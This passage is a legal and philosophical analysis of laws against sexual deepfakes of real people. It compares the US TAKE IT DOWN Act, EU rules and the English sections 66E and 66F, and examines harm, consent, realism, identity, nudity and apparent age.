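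Platforms may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects them from most liability for what their users post. It does not block federal criminal charges. Greeno thinks it does not block any enforcement of the Act, but the Congressional Research Service treats whether it limits the FTC's civil powers as an open question, because Congress did not explain how the two laws interact.

### Prosecutions and enforcement

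James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Act. According to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He made fake videos of one woman having sex with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He also demanded nude photographs from victims' mothers and threatened to circulate fakes of their daughters if they refused.

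Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that he was sentenced to 15 years in prison in September. The single charge under the Act can account for at most two of those years. He had also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse using the faces of local boys. His intent to cause harm was obvious, so the case did little to test the limits of the new offence.

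Two cases in New York may test them further. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Cornelius Shannon with posting sexual fakes of roughly 90 women and Arturo Hernandez with posting fakes of roughly 50, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. The alleged victims include actresses, singers and politicians, and Hernandez's also include women who are not public figures. The announcement does not mention a grudge against any of them. If the men posted the fakes for an audience and not to hurt anyone, prosecutors will have to prove that the women suffered harm. The inclusion of politicians among the alleged victims also suggests that the Department does not consider a sexual fake a matter of public concern merely because it shows an elected official.

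In *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck reviewed the federal cases he could find by July 2026 and counted only these three. He thinks the Act works against prolific offenders, who attract police attention, but doubts that it will do much about a former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images of one person. Strahler's first victim went to the local police, who arrested him, but he carried on after his release.

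Authorities have also acted against websites. Besides the June seizure, they took over two sites in October that carried both CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. The US Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026), however, concerns a wider operation and not only fakes. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites when the removal duty began, according to Newsroom America, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites victims to complain about platforms that miss the deadline. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the Act is constitutional.

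*Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, notes that the Act gives victims no express right to sue. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over real intimate images, but courts have not settled whether it covers fakes.

### Three ways to write the offence

The EU took a different approach to harm in Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women, which member states must put into national law by June 2027. Article 5 covers making or altering material so that someone appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, then making it accessible to the public without their consent. The conduct must be "likely to cause serious harm", so trivial cases are excluded, but a prosecutor does not have to prove that the harm happened or that the accused wanted it.

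English law relies on consent. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it is an offence to intentionally share an intimate photograph or film of someone, real or fake, without their consent and without reasonably believing that the person consented. Doing so to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification, is a more serious offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. For the basic offence, it is a defence to prove a reasonable excuse.

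England had tried an intent requirement first. Its 2015 offence applied only to people who meant to cause distress, and did not cover ordinary photographs altered to look sexual. In 2022 the Law Commission, which reviews English law, recommended replacing the offence. People also share sexual images without consent to amuse friends, gain status or make money, and they could not be convicted under the 2015 offence unless they also meant to cause distress.

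The American offence partly avoids that problem by accepting actual harm in place of intent. It still doesn't cover a man who sells fakes of a woman who never finds out, unless a prosecutor can show that they damaged her reputation or finances. Oddly, this makes him harder to convict if he hides the sales from her well.

| Who shares the fake | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU directive (minimum) | English offences |
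|---|---|---|---|
| A former partner who posts it to humiliate her | Covered | Covered if serious harm is likely | Covered, with the higher maximum |
| A stranger who posts it for amusement or money, and she is distressed | Covered | Covered if serious harm is likely | Covered |
| The same stranger, but she never learns of it and nobody can prove harm | Missed | Covered if serious harm is likely | Covered |
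| Someone who sends it to one friend | Doubtful | Probably missed | Covered |
| Someone who reposts a fake that another person made | Covered if he intends or causes harm | Doubtful | Covered |

The last two rows of the EU column depend on the directive's wording. Sending an image to one friend does not normally make it accessible to the public, and the provision on altered material describes one person who both makes and publishes the image. Some member states already go further, as the directive allows.

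The English rule misses the fewest offenders, but it gives the accused less protection. A woman who forwards a fake of a friend to warn her about it has shared the image and must rely on the friend's likely consent or on a reasonable excuse. Under the American Act, the prosecutor would have to prove harm, and the Act expressly exempts disclosures reasonably intended to help the person shown. American legislators also have less freedom to drop the harm element than the state rulings might suggest. The laws in *Austin*, *Casillas* and *Katz* had no harm element, but they were kept narrow by applying only to images that were private in origin. A law on fakes that required only a lack of consent would have neither that limit nor a harm element.

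### A colleague and a head of government

In test case 3, a man posts a fake nude of a colleague. In England he is guilty whatever his motive, unless he can prove a reasonable excuse or could reasonably have believed she agreed. In the United States he is guilty if he meant to harm her or if she suffers harm, which she probably will once people at work see it. The directive may not require member states to punish him, because a nude is not obviously an image of someone "engaged in sexually explicit activities".

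Test case 7, the explicit satire of a head of government, is harder. An obvious cartoon falls outside both the American and the English offences because it does not look like a photograph. But suppose a photorealistic picture shows a prime minister in bed with an oil executive, as a comment on energy policy. The prime minister has not consented, and the satirist surely hopes to damage his reputation.

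Under the American Act, the case would depend on public concern. The Act does not define the phrase, but in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to speech relating to "any matter of political, social, or other concern to the community". Energy policy easily qualifies. But the Act's test is whether "what is depicted" is of public concern, and a prosecutor could argue that the sexual encounter depicted is not, because it never took place. A court would have good reason to consider the picture's message instead, because punishing political satire under the Act would conflict with the First Amendment.

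Reading the exception that broadly would let anyone who makes pornography of a politician add a political caption and call it satire. Greeno offers an easier example, in which a politician makes a sexual fake of a rival and a commentator publishes clips from it. In that case the fake is itself the news, so the exception protects the commentator without protecting the politician who made it.

The EU directive leaves national courts to decide the satirist's case, since Article 5 applies without prejudice to freedom of expression and of the arts. English law has no exception for public concern. The satirist would have to persuade a court that political comment was a reasonable excuse, or that convicting him would violate his right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. Much satire is meant to humiliate, and if prosecutors charged him with intending to humiliate the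 prime minister, he could not use the reasonable-excuse defence.

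## Making a fake sexual image that is never shared

Test case 2 is the hardest one for a harm-based rule. A man makes a fake nude from a colleague's photograph and keeps it on his own computer. The woman is real and recognisable, and she did not agree to it. But she never finds out and nobody else sees the image, so he has damaged neither her reputation nor her peace of mind, and it is difficult to say what harm he has done her.

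Legislators disagree about him too. He has committed a crime in England and in South Korea, but generally not under US federal law.

### The argument that he harms nobody

The argument against punishing someone who makes a fake sexual image and never shares it has three premises. An act harms a person only if it makes her life go worse. An image that she never learns about, and that only its maker sees, does not make her life go worse. The state should punish people only for harming others.

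The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a qualified version of the last premise in four books published between 1984 and 1988. He defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. He thought the state could also punish some acts that cause serious offence, meaning disgust, shame and similar states of mind that one person wrongfully causes in another. He called an immoral act that caused neither "harmless wrongdoing", and thought its immorality was almost never a good enough reason to make it a crime.

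Offence does not help to justify a ban here, because the woman cannot be offended by a picture she does not know about. Other people may be disgusted to think that men make such pictures at home. Feinberg gave little weight to offence of that kind, since almost any private conduct disgusts somebody.

Whether the colleague is harmed is less clear, because Feinberg thought people could be harmed without knowing it. If someone spreads lies about you in a town you never visit, your interest in a good name suffers even if you never hear the lies. A private fake does not damage the colleague's reputation. But if she also has an interest in deciding who may make sexual pictures of her, the man has set back that interest and, on Feinberg's definition, harmed her. The second premise therefore depends on which interests count.

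### The pervert's dilemma

If a man only imagined a colleague naked, few people would say that he had wronged her. In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman asked why a private deepfake should be any different, and called the problem the pervert's dilemma.

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, sets out his example. One person uses pictures that another has posted publicly to make a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that she can never find out and that nobody else can ever see it. Öhman expects most people to feel that the maker has still done something wrong. That leaves three claims that cannot all be true:

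1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally acceptable.
3. If nobody else can ever discover or see the deepfake, there is no morally relevant difference between it and a fantasy.

Hardly anyone gives up the second claim, but some philosophers doubt the first. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argue that distributing a deepfake is inherently wrong because it tampers with the victim's social identity, but they concede that this objection does not obviously apply to someone who makes one and guards it for himself. A criminologist makes a related case against prosecution in The Conversation's *Addressing deepfake porn doesn't require new criminal laws*, warning that criminal laws against deepfake porn can restrict sexual fantasy.

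Most of the replies challenge the third claim.

### The risk of a leak

No technology can guarantee that a picture stays secret. Allen (2022) argues in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* that hackers or others may leak a fake once it exists, and that its maker is responsible for exposing the victim to that risk. The maker might also change his mind and post the picture himself, for example after a quarrel.

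This argument works only if making the picture significantly raises the chance of serious harm and the maker has no right to impose that risk on her. The first premise is open to doubt, because no published figure seems to exist for how many privately made fakes reach other people, and someone who deletes the picture an hour later creates very little risk.

A man who keeps real nudes that a former girlfriend sent him creates at least as much risk as a man who keeps a fake, and a leak would expose her actual body. Keeping such pictures was legal in England and Wales when the Law Commission reviewed the law in 2022, and the Commission recommended no change. If making the fake should be a crime and keeping the real picture should not, the risk of a leak cannot be the whole explanation. The obvious difference is that the former girlfriend agreed to the picture being made.

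### Consent to the image itself

*Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (Benn, 2025) starts from real recordings. Suppose a hidden camera in a rented flat films a couple having sex. There was nothing wrong with the sex, so the wrong must lie in filming it without their agreement. Benn concludes that a sexual image requires its own consent, separate from consent to the act it shows.

She then argues that the same requirement applies to fakes. A photograph is "of" a person because it looks like them and because a camera recorded them. A deepfake made from the photograph usually keeps both connections. If adding sexual content turns a picture of someone into pornography, the maker needs that person's consent, even if nobody else sees the result.

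A critic can reject the inference from the hidden camera to the fake, because the camera captured something true and private about the couple. Benn accepts that a fake reveals nothing private and only simulates a violation of privacy, so she rests her case on consent. But the critic can answer that consent was necessary in the flat because of the intrusion, and that making a fake involves no intrusion.

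Her account may also cover too much. She adopts a definition under which an ordinary picture can become pornography because of how its intended audience is likely to use it. By that definition, a man who saves his colleague's beach photographs in a folder for sexual use has arguably made pornography with himself as the audience, though few people would want to prosecute him.

Kirkpatrick compares the private deepfake to trespass. A stranger who walks through your house while you are out wrongs you even if he damages nothing, because you have the right to decide who comes in. Kirkpatrick argues that people have similar authority over the use of their faces and bodies to generate performances they never gave. A fantasy stays in somebody's head, and a portrait painter interprets a sitter through his own skill, but deepfake software processes a person's features to manufacture something she appears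 to do. On this view, the third claim in the dilemma is false even if the picture stays secret forever.

The distinction between painting and software is hard to defend, because a skilled illustrator could paint a photorealistic nude from the same photograph, and Kirkpatrick's account seems to allow it. A fake video of the colleague dancing would also violate her authority in the same way, so the argument does not explain why legislators should single out sexual images. Showing that an act wrongs somebody does not show that the state should imprison people for it. Trespass in England, for example, is usually a matter for a civil claim. Kirkpatrick admits to "a genuine intuition stalemate" with readers who see nothing wrong in a private deepfake, and offers the theory to those who already think it is wrong.

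In a 2019 article on sexual privacy, the law professor Danielle Citron argued that control over one's body and intimate life deserves special legal protection because it is essential to autonomy and equal standing. She thought deepfake sex videos violate this control, even though the bodies in them belong to other people, because they give the victim a sexual identity she did not choose and display it to others.

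Only part of this applies to a picture that nobody else sees. A defender of a creation offence can say that choosing one's sexual identity matters regardless of the audience, but then has to explain why a fantasy does not violate the same choice. Baroness Owen, who led the campaign for the English offence, said that women have lost the ability to choose "who owns sexually explicit images of them" (New Statesman, 2025). This suggests a possible difference, since someone can keep, copy and pass on an image but not a fantasy. That difference explains why making an image could violate the choice when a fantasy does not, but the explanation depends largely on the risk that others will see the image.

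A face-swapped video also uses a second woman, the performer whose face the maker replaces. Allen argues that the video violates the performer's autonomy as well as that of the woman whose face he adds. Benn's account supports this argument, because the camera recorded the performer's body even if no viewer could recognise it. Laws that protect identifiable people generally do not protect the performer.

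### Harm to women as a group

Öhman argues that a private deepfake is no worse than a fantasy when considered by itself, but that it should be judged as part of the wider practice of making deepfakes. Öhman thinks this practice helps to reduce women to sexual objects, even if no single video makes a measurable difference. The New Statesman cites research finding that 98% of deepfakes are sexually explicit and that 99% of those show women or girls.

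This justifies punishing the man with the colleague's picture only if the practice harms women, private pictures contribute to that harm, and it is fair to punish one person for a contribution too small to notice. Legislators routinely accept the third condition. For example, they require drivers to have their exhaust tested, although one car has no measurable effect on a city's air.

The contribution of private pictures is harder to establish. A picture that only its maker sees cannot change how other men view women. Allen suggests another way such pictures could matter. Women who know that anyone can turn their photographs into pornography may post less or leave social media, even if they don't know of any particular picture. But the research Allen cites is about women's responses to online abuse and the sharing of intimate images, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of making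 images privately.

Kirkpatrick objects that a private deepfake would also wrong a rich and powerful man, so the oppression of women cannot fully explain the wrong. This is a fair objection to Öhman's account, but it matters less to a legislature, which can have several reasons for one law and can protect men without claiming that they face the same problem.

### Sobel on outrageous pictures

In the United States, a creation offence must also survive the First Amendment. Sobel (2026) argues in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* that legislators misdescribe what they are banning when their statutes refer to "digital forgeries" and "false" images, as if the problem were deception. Defamation doesn't explain these laws, because they usually cover fakes that are labelled as fake, and privacy doesn't either, because a fake discloses no private facts.

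Sobel concludes that the laws really prohibit outrageous depictions of real people. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, calls this a theory of offensive appropriation, in which the maker uses somebody's realistic likeness in a highly offensive way. Sobel thinks legislators are right to object to this, but he worries that American courts are hostile to laws that forbid expression because it is outrageous, and that calling a fictional picture a forgery only postpones the problem.

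The review highlights his comparison of deepfakes with written sexual fantasies, which American courts generally protect even if they concern real people and are deeply disturbing. Like a written fantasy about a real person, a labelled deepfake depicts someone without claiming that the events happened. If the law may treat the two differently, the reason must be the effect of a realistic picture.

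That reason is weakest for a picture nobody else sees. A picture that stays secret outrages no one, and although a colleague might be distressed to discover one of herself, reading the man's diary might distress her just as much. The state rulings on intimate images upheld laws against disclosure, so they would give little support to a prosecutor defending a ban on private making. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that even laws against sharing AI-generated images fail strict scrutiny if the maker used public photographs and there is no individual injury. Secret making may not cause the individual injury that sharing often does. The defence could also cite *Stanley* and *Anderegg*, which protect some private possession at home.

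### The Law Commission's recommendation

The British debate was more about whether the state should ban private making than about whether it had the power to. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) recommended making it an offence to share a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to threaten to share one, but not to make one. The Commission had heard that making such images might be common and could cause harms similar to those of other abuse, but it found that most of the harm arose when somebody shared an image or threatened to.

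According to Allen, the full report accepted that making a deepfake violates the subject's sexual autonomy. But it said that a woman who does not know about the image suffers little or no harm, so a criminal offence would restrict the maker's freedom of expression too much.

The Law Commission also rejected a possession offence. It feared criminalising people who had forgotten where they had stored an image, and thought the police could not act on every report.

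Allen accuses the Law Commission of inconsistency. It decided against recommending a ban on making these images because of the lack of harm, yet it recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove harm for any of its new offences. She argues that if an offence does not require harm, the wrong must lie in the act itself. This confuses the reason for creating an offence with what prosecutors must prove. The Law Commission left out proof of harm because requiring it would burden victims and obstruct prosecutions, not because it thought harm irrelevant.

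Her comparison with secret photography is more damaging. The Law Commission thought that secretly taking a nude photograph violates the victim's autonomy whether or not she knows, and should be a crime. It distinguished this from making a fake image by saying that taking an image violates privacy in a more tangible way. That is true, since the photographer sees the victim's real body. But the Commission's view of secret photography implies that a victim's ignorance of an image does not by itself make the conduct harmless. The disagreement is about how much a violation of autonomy matters when there is no intrusion.

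### Sections 66E and 66F

Both Conservative and Labour governments later promised to ban making sexual deepfakes. Baroness Owen pressed the issue in the House of Lords, and the government agreed to legislate through a data bill. A minister said the offence would have "no additional intent element", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

The resulting provision, *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult*, added sections 66E and 66F to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Both sections have been in force since February 2026.

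Section 66E applies the consent test from the English sharing offences to anyone who intentionally creates a "purported intimate image" of another person. The image must look like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. Retouching a real nude does not count unless the result shows something intimate that the original did not or adds a person. The prosecutor does not have to prove a motive, harm or a plan to share the image. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, an unlimited fine or both.

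The accused can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. A minister acknowledged that it was "perfectly legitimate" to ask what such an excuse could be, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*. Someone testing a company's safeguards might have one. The government must review within two years how the defence is operating.

Section 66F covers people who ask someone else to make the image. Peers wanted this because the makers are often abroad, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) records. The requester is guilty even if nobody makes the image, and regardless of where the person they asked is. Accepting an offer to make an image can count as a request. Asking for a particular detail in an image that someone else has requested is a separate offence.

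Parliament also allowed more time to prosecute these offences, because a victim may not learn of a secret image until long after it is made. Magistrates' courts can normally try an offence only if the case starts within six months. For these offences, prosecutors have six months from when they obtain enough evidence, up to three years after the offence.

The philosophers' example of a picture that nobody ever discovers will never reach a court. A prosecutor will usually need the woman's evidence to prove that she did not consent, so she will have learned of the picture by then. She may learn of it only because the police tell her. Enforcing the law then has a real drawback, because it makes her aware of a violation she might never have felt. Without such a law, however, police who found the picture on a man's computer could do nothing about it.

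### South Korea, the United States and elsewhere

South Korea used to punish making a sexual deepfake only if the maker intended to distribute it. In 2024 its legislators removed that requirement and made it a crime to possess, buy, save or watch one. This went against both of the Law Commission's recommendations. Punishing viewers can be defended as a way to reduce demand, but it can also criminalize someone who had no contact with the maker and has never met the woman shown.

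Bailie compares the maximum prison sentences in several legal systems. The table adds the English figure from the statute.

| Legal system | Making a fake for private use | Keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7 years | 3 years |
| Netherlands | 1 year | 1 year |
| England and Wales | 6 months | Not covered by sections 66E and 66F |
| Florida | 5 years | 5 years, but only with intent to promote it maliciously |
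| US federal law | No general offence for images of adults | No general offence for images of adults |

Texas also punishes making such an image, with up to a year in prison. In Australia, New South Wales and South Australia criminalise creating one, while the federal offence covers transmitting it, and having made it is an aggravating factor. Scotland and Northern Ireland have consulted on offences like the English ones.

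The man who made a fake nude of his colleague is therefore guilty under Florida law, assuming the law survives a First Amendment challenge, but not under federal law.

### What a generating service can know

A company that runs an image generator has to decide whether to produce an image before it can know whether the user will share it, so it cannot apply a rule that depends on sharing. The English offence applies whether or not the image is shared, but it depends on consent, which the company cannot observe either.

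The argument that a private picture harms nobody is much weaker for a company than for the man at his computer in Öhman's example. The example requires that nobody else can access the picture, but an online service produces it on its own machines and may store it there. The company also has to consider all its users. If they posted only one in a hundred of the pictures, a service that granted a million such requests would have supplied 10,000 posted fakes. The real proportion is unknown, but it would have to be extremely small for the company to assume that no one would suffer.

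Most of the Law Commission's reasons for caution concerned punishment. A company that refuses to generate an image does not send anyone to prison, use police time or criminalise somebody who has forgotten about an old file. It can reasonably refuse even if a legislature would be wrong to make creating the image a crime.

Refusal may also keep the user from committing an offence. Section 66F covers requests made to people, which probably excludes prompts typed into software. If the generator produces the picture, the user probably counts as its creator under section 66E. If it refuses, he has probably committed neither offence, because English law does not generally punish attempts at crimes that only magistrates can try.

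The prohibition burdens adults who do consent, such as a woman who wants a sexual picture of herself. A company could check her identity and ask for her agreement, but it would have to collect sensitive information, and a mistake would harm someone else. If the company refuses, she loses fairly little, since she can still take a photograph.

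## How laws define realism, identity, nudity and apparent age

A law against fake nudes of real people still has to describe the images it covers. A court may accept that a woman was badly hurt and still acquit the man who posted the image because it looked too crude, nobody could be sure it showed her, or she was wearing a swimsuit in it.

Three recent texts define these terms differently: the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States, section 66E in England and Wales, and a ban on AI systems that produce such images, which the European Union added to its AI Act in 2026. Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains what the ban covers. Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

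### Realism

The US Congress covered only fakes that a reasonable person, viewing the picture as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the individual. Section 66E applies to an image that "appears to be, or to include" a photograph or film of the person. The EU ban covers "realistic" material. Recital 12 explains this as material that shows the person's face, voice or body "in a credible real-life manner".

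In the United States, a defendant who posts a convincing fake nude of a woman stamped "AI-generated" could argue that anyone who views the picture as a whole, including the stamp, can tell it from a real one. If that argument worked, anyone could escape the Act by adding a label. Prosecutors can reply that the test compares the depiction with an authentic one, and that a stamp does not alter the depiction. The Department of Justice seems to take this view, since it described the contents of CFAKE.com as digital forgeries even though the site's name indicated that they were fake. A label is less likely to matter in England, because a picture can still look like a photograph when it carries a notice that it is not one. It should not matter under the EU ban either, because the test in recital 12 is how credibly the image shows the person, not whether viewers are deceived.

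A visible flaw is a better defence in the United States than in England. The US standard is strict because the picture must be "indistinguishable" from a real photograph. If the woman has six fingers on one hand, a reasonable person who notices can tell the difference. In England, the picture need only appear to be a photograph, and this one may still do so, perhaps as a badly edited one.

Under the EU's wording, an image need not have a realistic setting or match the person's actual appearance, so it does not matter if the generator invented their body. But recital 12 excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible" depictions of a body, and image generators sometimes produce limbs that bend the wrong way. Read literally, the exclusion would make such an error a defence. The drafters more likely meant deliberate exaggeration, since they put impossible bodies beside cartoonish ones, and a court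 could reasonably read the exclusion that way.

The AI Act's separate rule on labelling deepfakes treats realism differently. *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports that under draft guidance on that rule, an AI-generated image of a human flying unaided would not count as a deepfake. A photorealistic nude of a real politician flying unaided over Brussels might therefore need no deepfake label but still fall under the ban, which applies regardless of the setting.

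A cartoon of a real woman falls outside all three laws, however explicit or cruel it is. A collage that pastes a photograph of her face onto a drawn naked body is harder to classify. The American Act does not apply, because the collage does not pass for an authentic picture. The EU ban probably does not apply either, because the body is cartoonish. But the English offence covers an image that appears to "include" a photograph of the person, and this one plainly does. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the collage appears to show her in an intimate state, and the defence would argue that it shows only her face and a drawing.

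The table assumes that the woman is recognisable, that she did not consent and that every other part of the rule is met.

| Picture | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Section 66E | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing fake with a label | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Fake with a visible flaw | Doubtful | Covered if it still looks like a photograph | Probably covered |
| Photographed face on a drawn body | Not covered | Arguable | Probably not covered |
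| Cartoon | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The EU ban also covers sound, whereas the American and English definitions cover only visual material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's text, which lists "images, videos, audio or similar material". Audio in a cloned voice that seems to record a real woman having sex could therefore fall under the ban even without a picture.

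All these realism requirements are hard to reconcile with the idea that sexual fakes violate a person's dignity. If the wrong lies in using someone's face sexually without permission, a crude collage wrongs that person too. Legislators still have a practical reason to require realism, because it keeps most caricature and drawn satire out of the criminal courts, but it also leaves some humiliating pictures lawful.

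### Identity

All three laws require a recognisable person, but they are much less clear about who has to be able to recognise her.

The American Act requires that the person's "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" be displayed in connection with the image, and gives a unique birthmark as an example. The Act applies a reasonable person test to whether the fake looks authentic, but not to whether the person is identifiable. Strangers could recognise a film star but almost nobody else, so a test based on strangers would protect celebrities but not the colleague in test case 2. The sensible reading is that recognition by people who know the person depicted is enough.

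A picture therefore need not show a face. A distinctive tattoo can identify someone to her friends, and the definition covers a person who appears only "in part". In a face-swapped video, the performer whose face was replaced may also be identifiable if her tattoo is still visible. If she sold the original footage, though, the Act's condition about voluntary commercial exposure would be an obstacle.

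Cases where only a caption identifies the person are harder. Suppose a man posts a headless nude that could be of anyone and writes his colleague's name underneath. Their coworkers will all think it is her, but a name is not a face or a likeness, and calling it a "distinguishing characteristic" stretches the phrase, since the statute's examples are physical features. The case is easier if he posts her ordinary portrait next to the nude, because her face is then displayed in connection with it.

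In England the image must appear to be a photograph or film "of the person". A jury might accept that a caption makes an anonymous body appear to be the complainant's, but the defence would argue that the caption, not the image, creates that appearance. The definition of an identifiable person that Mai and colleagues use avoids this dispute because it also takes into account whatever accompanies the image.

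EU law may reach the same result through data protection. Recital 12 requires that services intended for making intimate images collect and prove consent in compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The ban's description of consent as "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" also comes from that law. A court deciding what "identifiable" means will probably look to the GDPR too. The GDPR treats a person as identifiable if someone can identify her directly or indirectly, for example by name, so on that reading the caption would count.

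The GDPR's approach could go much further, because its recitals take account of any means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. Face-search websites can match a stranger's photograph with others online, so a woman might be identifiable from a fake even if no human viewer would recognise her. This would help victims, since a harasser can use the same websites. It would be difficult for a company, which might be responsible for recognising people whom none of its staff could recognise.

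Lookalikes and composites also test the identity requirement. An image generator may invent a face that happens to resemble a real woman in another country. If her friends believe the picture shows her, she suffers as much as if someone had used her photograph. But the maker had never heard of her and did not intend to depict her, so he lacks the state of mind that the English and American offences require. A maker who did have her in mind and altered the face slightly will also deny intending to depict her, and the prosecutor will need his prompts or source photographs to show otherwise. A face blended from two women's photographs may be recognisable as one of them, both or neither. If neither woman is recognisable, the law does not protect them, even though the maker used their photographs.

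A man might type a colleague's name into an image generator that was not trained on pictures of her and get a sexual image of nobody in particular. Under the English offences, he has probably not created an image of her, although, oddly, asking a friend for the same fake would have been a crime.

### Nudity

Recital 12 lists the intimate parts as "notably" the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. "Notably" suggests the list is not quite complete. The ban also covers realistic depictions of sexually explicit activity, even if none of these parts is visible. It excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate part and show no such activity.

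The English definition of an intimate state, which section 66E takes from the sharing offences, is broader. It covers sexual acts, using the toilet, and exposed genitals, buttocks and breasts. A body part counts as exposed if it is visible through wet or transparent clothing, or covered only by underwear. The American Act uses the definition in the 2022 federal law on real intimate images, which covers sexually explicit conduct and the "uncovered" genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, but not the buttocks.

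Now suppose the man uploads a photograph of his colleague and asks for an image of her in less clothing, rather than a nude.

| What she appears to wear | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Section 66E | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque underwear | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, unless it leaves the buttocks or breasts exposed |
| A bikini | Not covered | Uncertain | Not covered, with the same exception |
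| Transparent clothing | Doubtful | Covered if intimate parts are visible | Probably covered if intimate parts are visible |

The table assumes an ordinary pose, because a picture of sexual activity can fall under any of the three laws whatever she is wearing.

It is unclear whether an image of someone in a bikini counts as intimate in England, because the definition mentions underwear but not swimwear. A bikini covers about as much as underwear does, and a woman who has been digitally undressed to that point may not care which one the image shows. On the other hand, people wear bikinis in public, and treating every bikini as underwear would make ordinary holiday pictures intimate images. The defence would argue that Parliament left out swimwear for that reason.

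For transparent clothing, the American text depends on whether a nipple under sheer fabric is "uncovered", which in ordinary English it is not. The test in Recital 12 is whether intimate parts are "revealed" or "exposed", and those words fit a nipple that the viewer can see through the fabric. The exception for exposed buttocks would bring a picture of the colleague in a thong within the EU ban, while one in an ordinary bikini would stay outside it.

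Recital 12 describes software that shows shoppers how clothes would look on them as lawful if it exposes no intimate parts, or if the person shown has explicitly consented. It treats medical imaging similarly, with an additional allowance for patients who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. A broader definition of nudity would have put more of these uses at risk, and requiring explicit consent would have protected only some of them.

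#### Edits to existing pictures

The EU ban applies to systems that "generate or manipulate" intimate material. An edit counts as manipulation if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or alters the nature of the sexual activity shown, even if the original is already a nude. Other edits do not count, and Recital 12 gives the examples of changing the background, adding a text heading and adjusting contrast or brightness.

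The English exclusion for retouched photographs is similar to the EU's, but adding a second person to a nude photograph can be enough to take the edit outside the English exclusion. In the EU, the addition must also increase exposure or change the activity.

Face swaps expose a problem in the EU wording. If a man replaces a performer's face in a pornographic picture with his colleague's, he changes neither the amount of exposed skin nor the sexual activity. Under a literal reading of the rule on edits, he has therefore not manipulated anything.

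The drafters cannot have meant this, because face-swapped pornography was among the best-known forms of the abuse they wanted to stop. A court could avoid the result in two ways. It could say that the software has *generated* a new image of the colleague's apparent intimate parts, and that the exclusion only limits the word "manipulate". Or it could compare the result with the man's starting picture of the colleague, in which she was dressed. Recital 14 supports the second reading, since it says the ban is aimed at uses that "increase the level of nudity or explicitness", and the colleague's level of nudity has increased. English law avoids the problem because its exclusion applies only to modifying a photograph or film of the same person, and the original pornographic picture was not of the colleague.

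The EU rule on edits permits adding text, but this can also do harm. Adding a woman's name to an anonymous nude of her exposes no more of her body, but may harm her more than any change to the picture. The rule leaves this to other laws.

#### Images that are not intimate

The British government is considering whether definitions based on nudity are too narrow. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) invited views over eight weeks on the use of real, altered, synthetic or avatar-based images to degrade or harm women and girls, including images that are not intimate. One of its examples is an ordinary social media photograph reposted with sexualised or degrading comments.

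In that example the picture itself is unobjectionable, and any harm depends on how someone uses it. A law on such conduct would be more purely harm-based than section 66E, because it would hardly need to describe the image. But it would need to describe the comments, and legislators would have to distinguish degrading remarks from rude or critical ones. That is harder than distinguishing a bare breast from a covered one, and the law would affect much more ordinary speech.

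### Apparent age

A person in a picture can have three ages: her actual age, the age stated by the maker, a caption or the person herself, and her apparent age, which is how old she looks. For a photograph of a real person, all three may exist and differ. An invented figure has only a stated age and an apparent age.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses the victim's actual age. It defines a minor as any individual under 18, so a fake of a 16-year-old falls under the offence for minors even if the software has made her look 30. England's section 66E instead uses apparent age, covering an image if the "predominant impression" is that the person shown is 18 or over, even if some of her physical features are those of a child. The same fake would therefore fall under the English offence for images of adults.

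If the predominant impression is of a child, the much more serious law on indecent pseudo-photographs can apply instead. The two rules are meant to fit together, but a figure who could equally well be 17 or 19 may be covered by neither, because the prosecutor has to prove one impression or the other beyond reasonable doubt and a jury might be unsure of both.

Apparent age appeals to legislators because it works where no birth certificate exists, but it disadvantages adults who look young. A 22-year-old who could pass for 16 may choose to be photographed naked, and proof of her date of birth will normally show that the photograph is lawful. If she makes an equivalent picture of herself with an image generator, its legality under English law depends on the impression it gives, so it may be illegal despite her real age. Online services are also more likely to refuse her requests than those of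 other women, though no child has been injured in either case.

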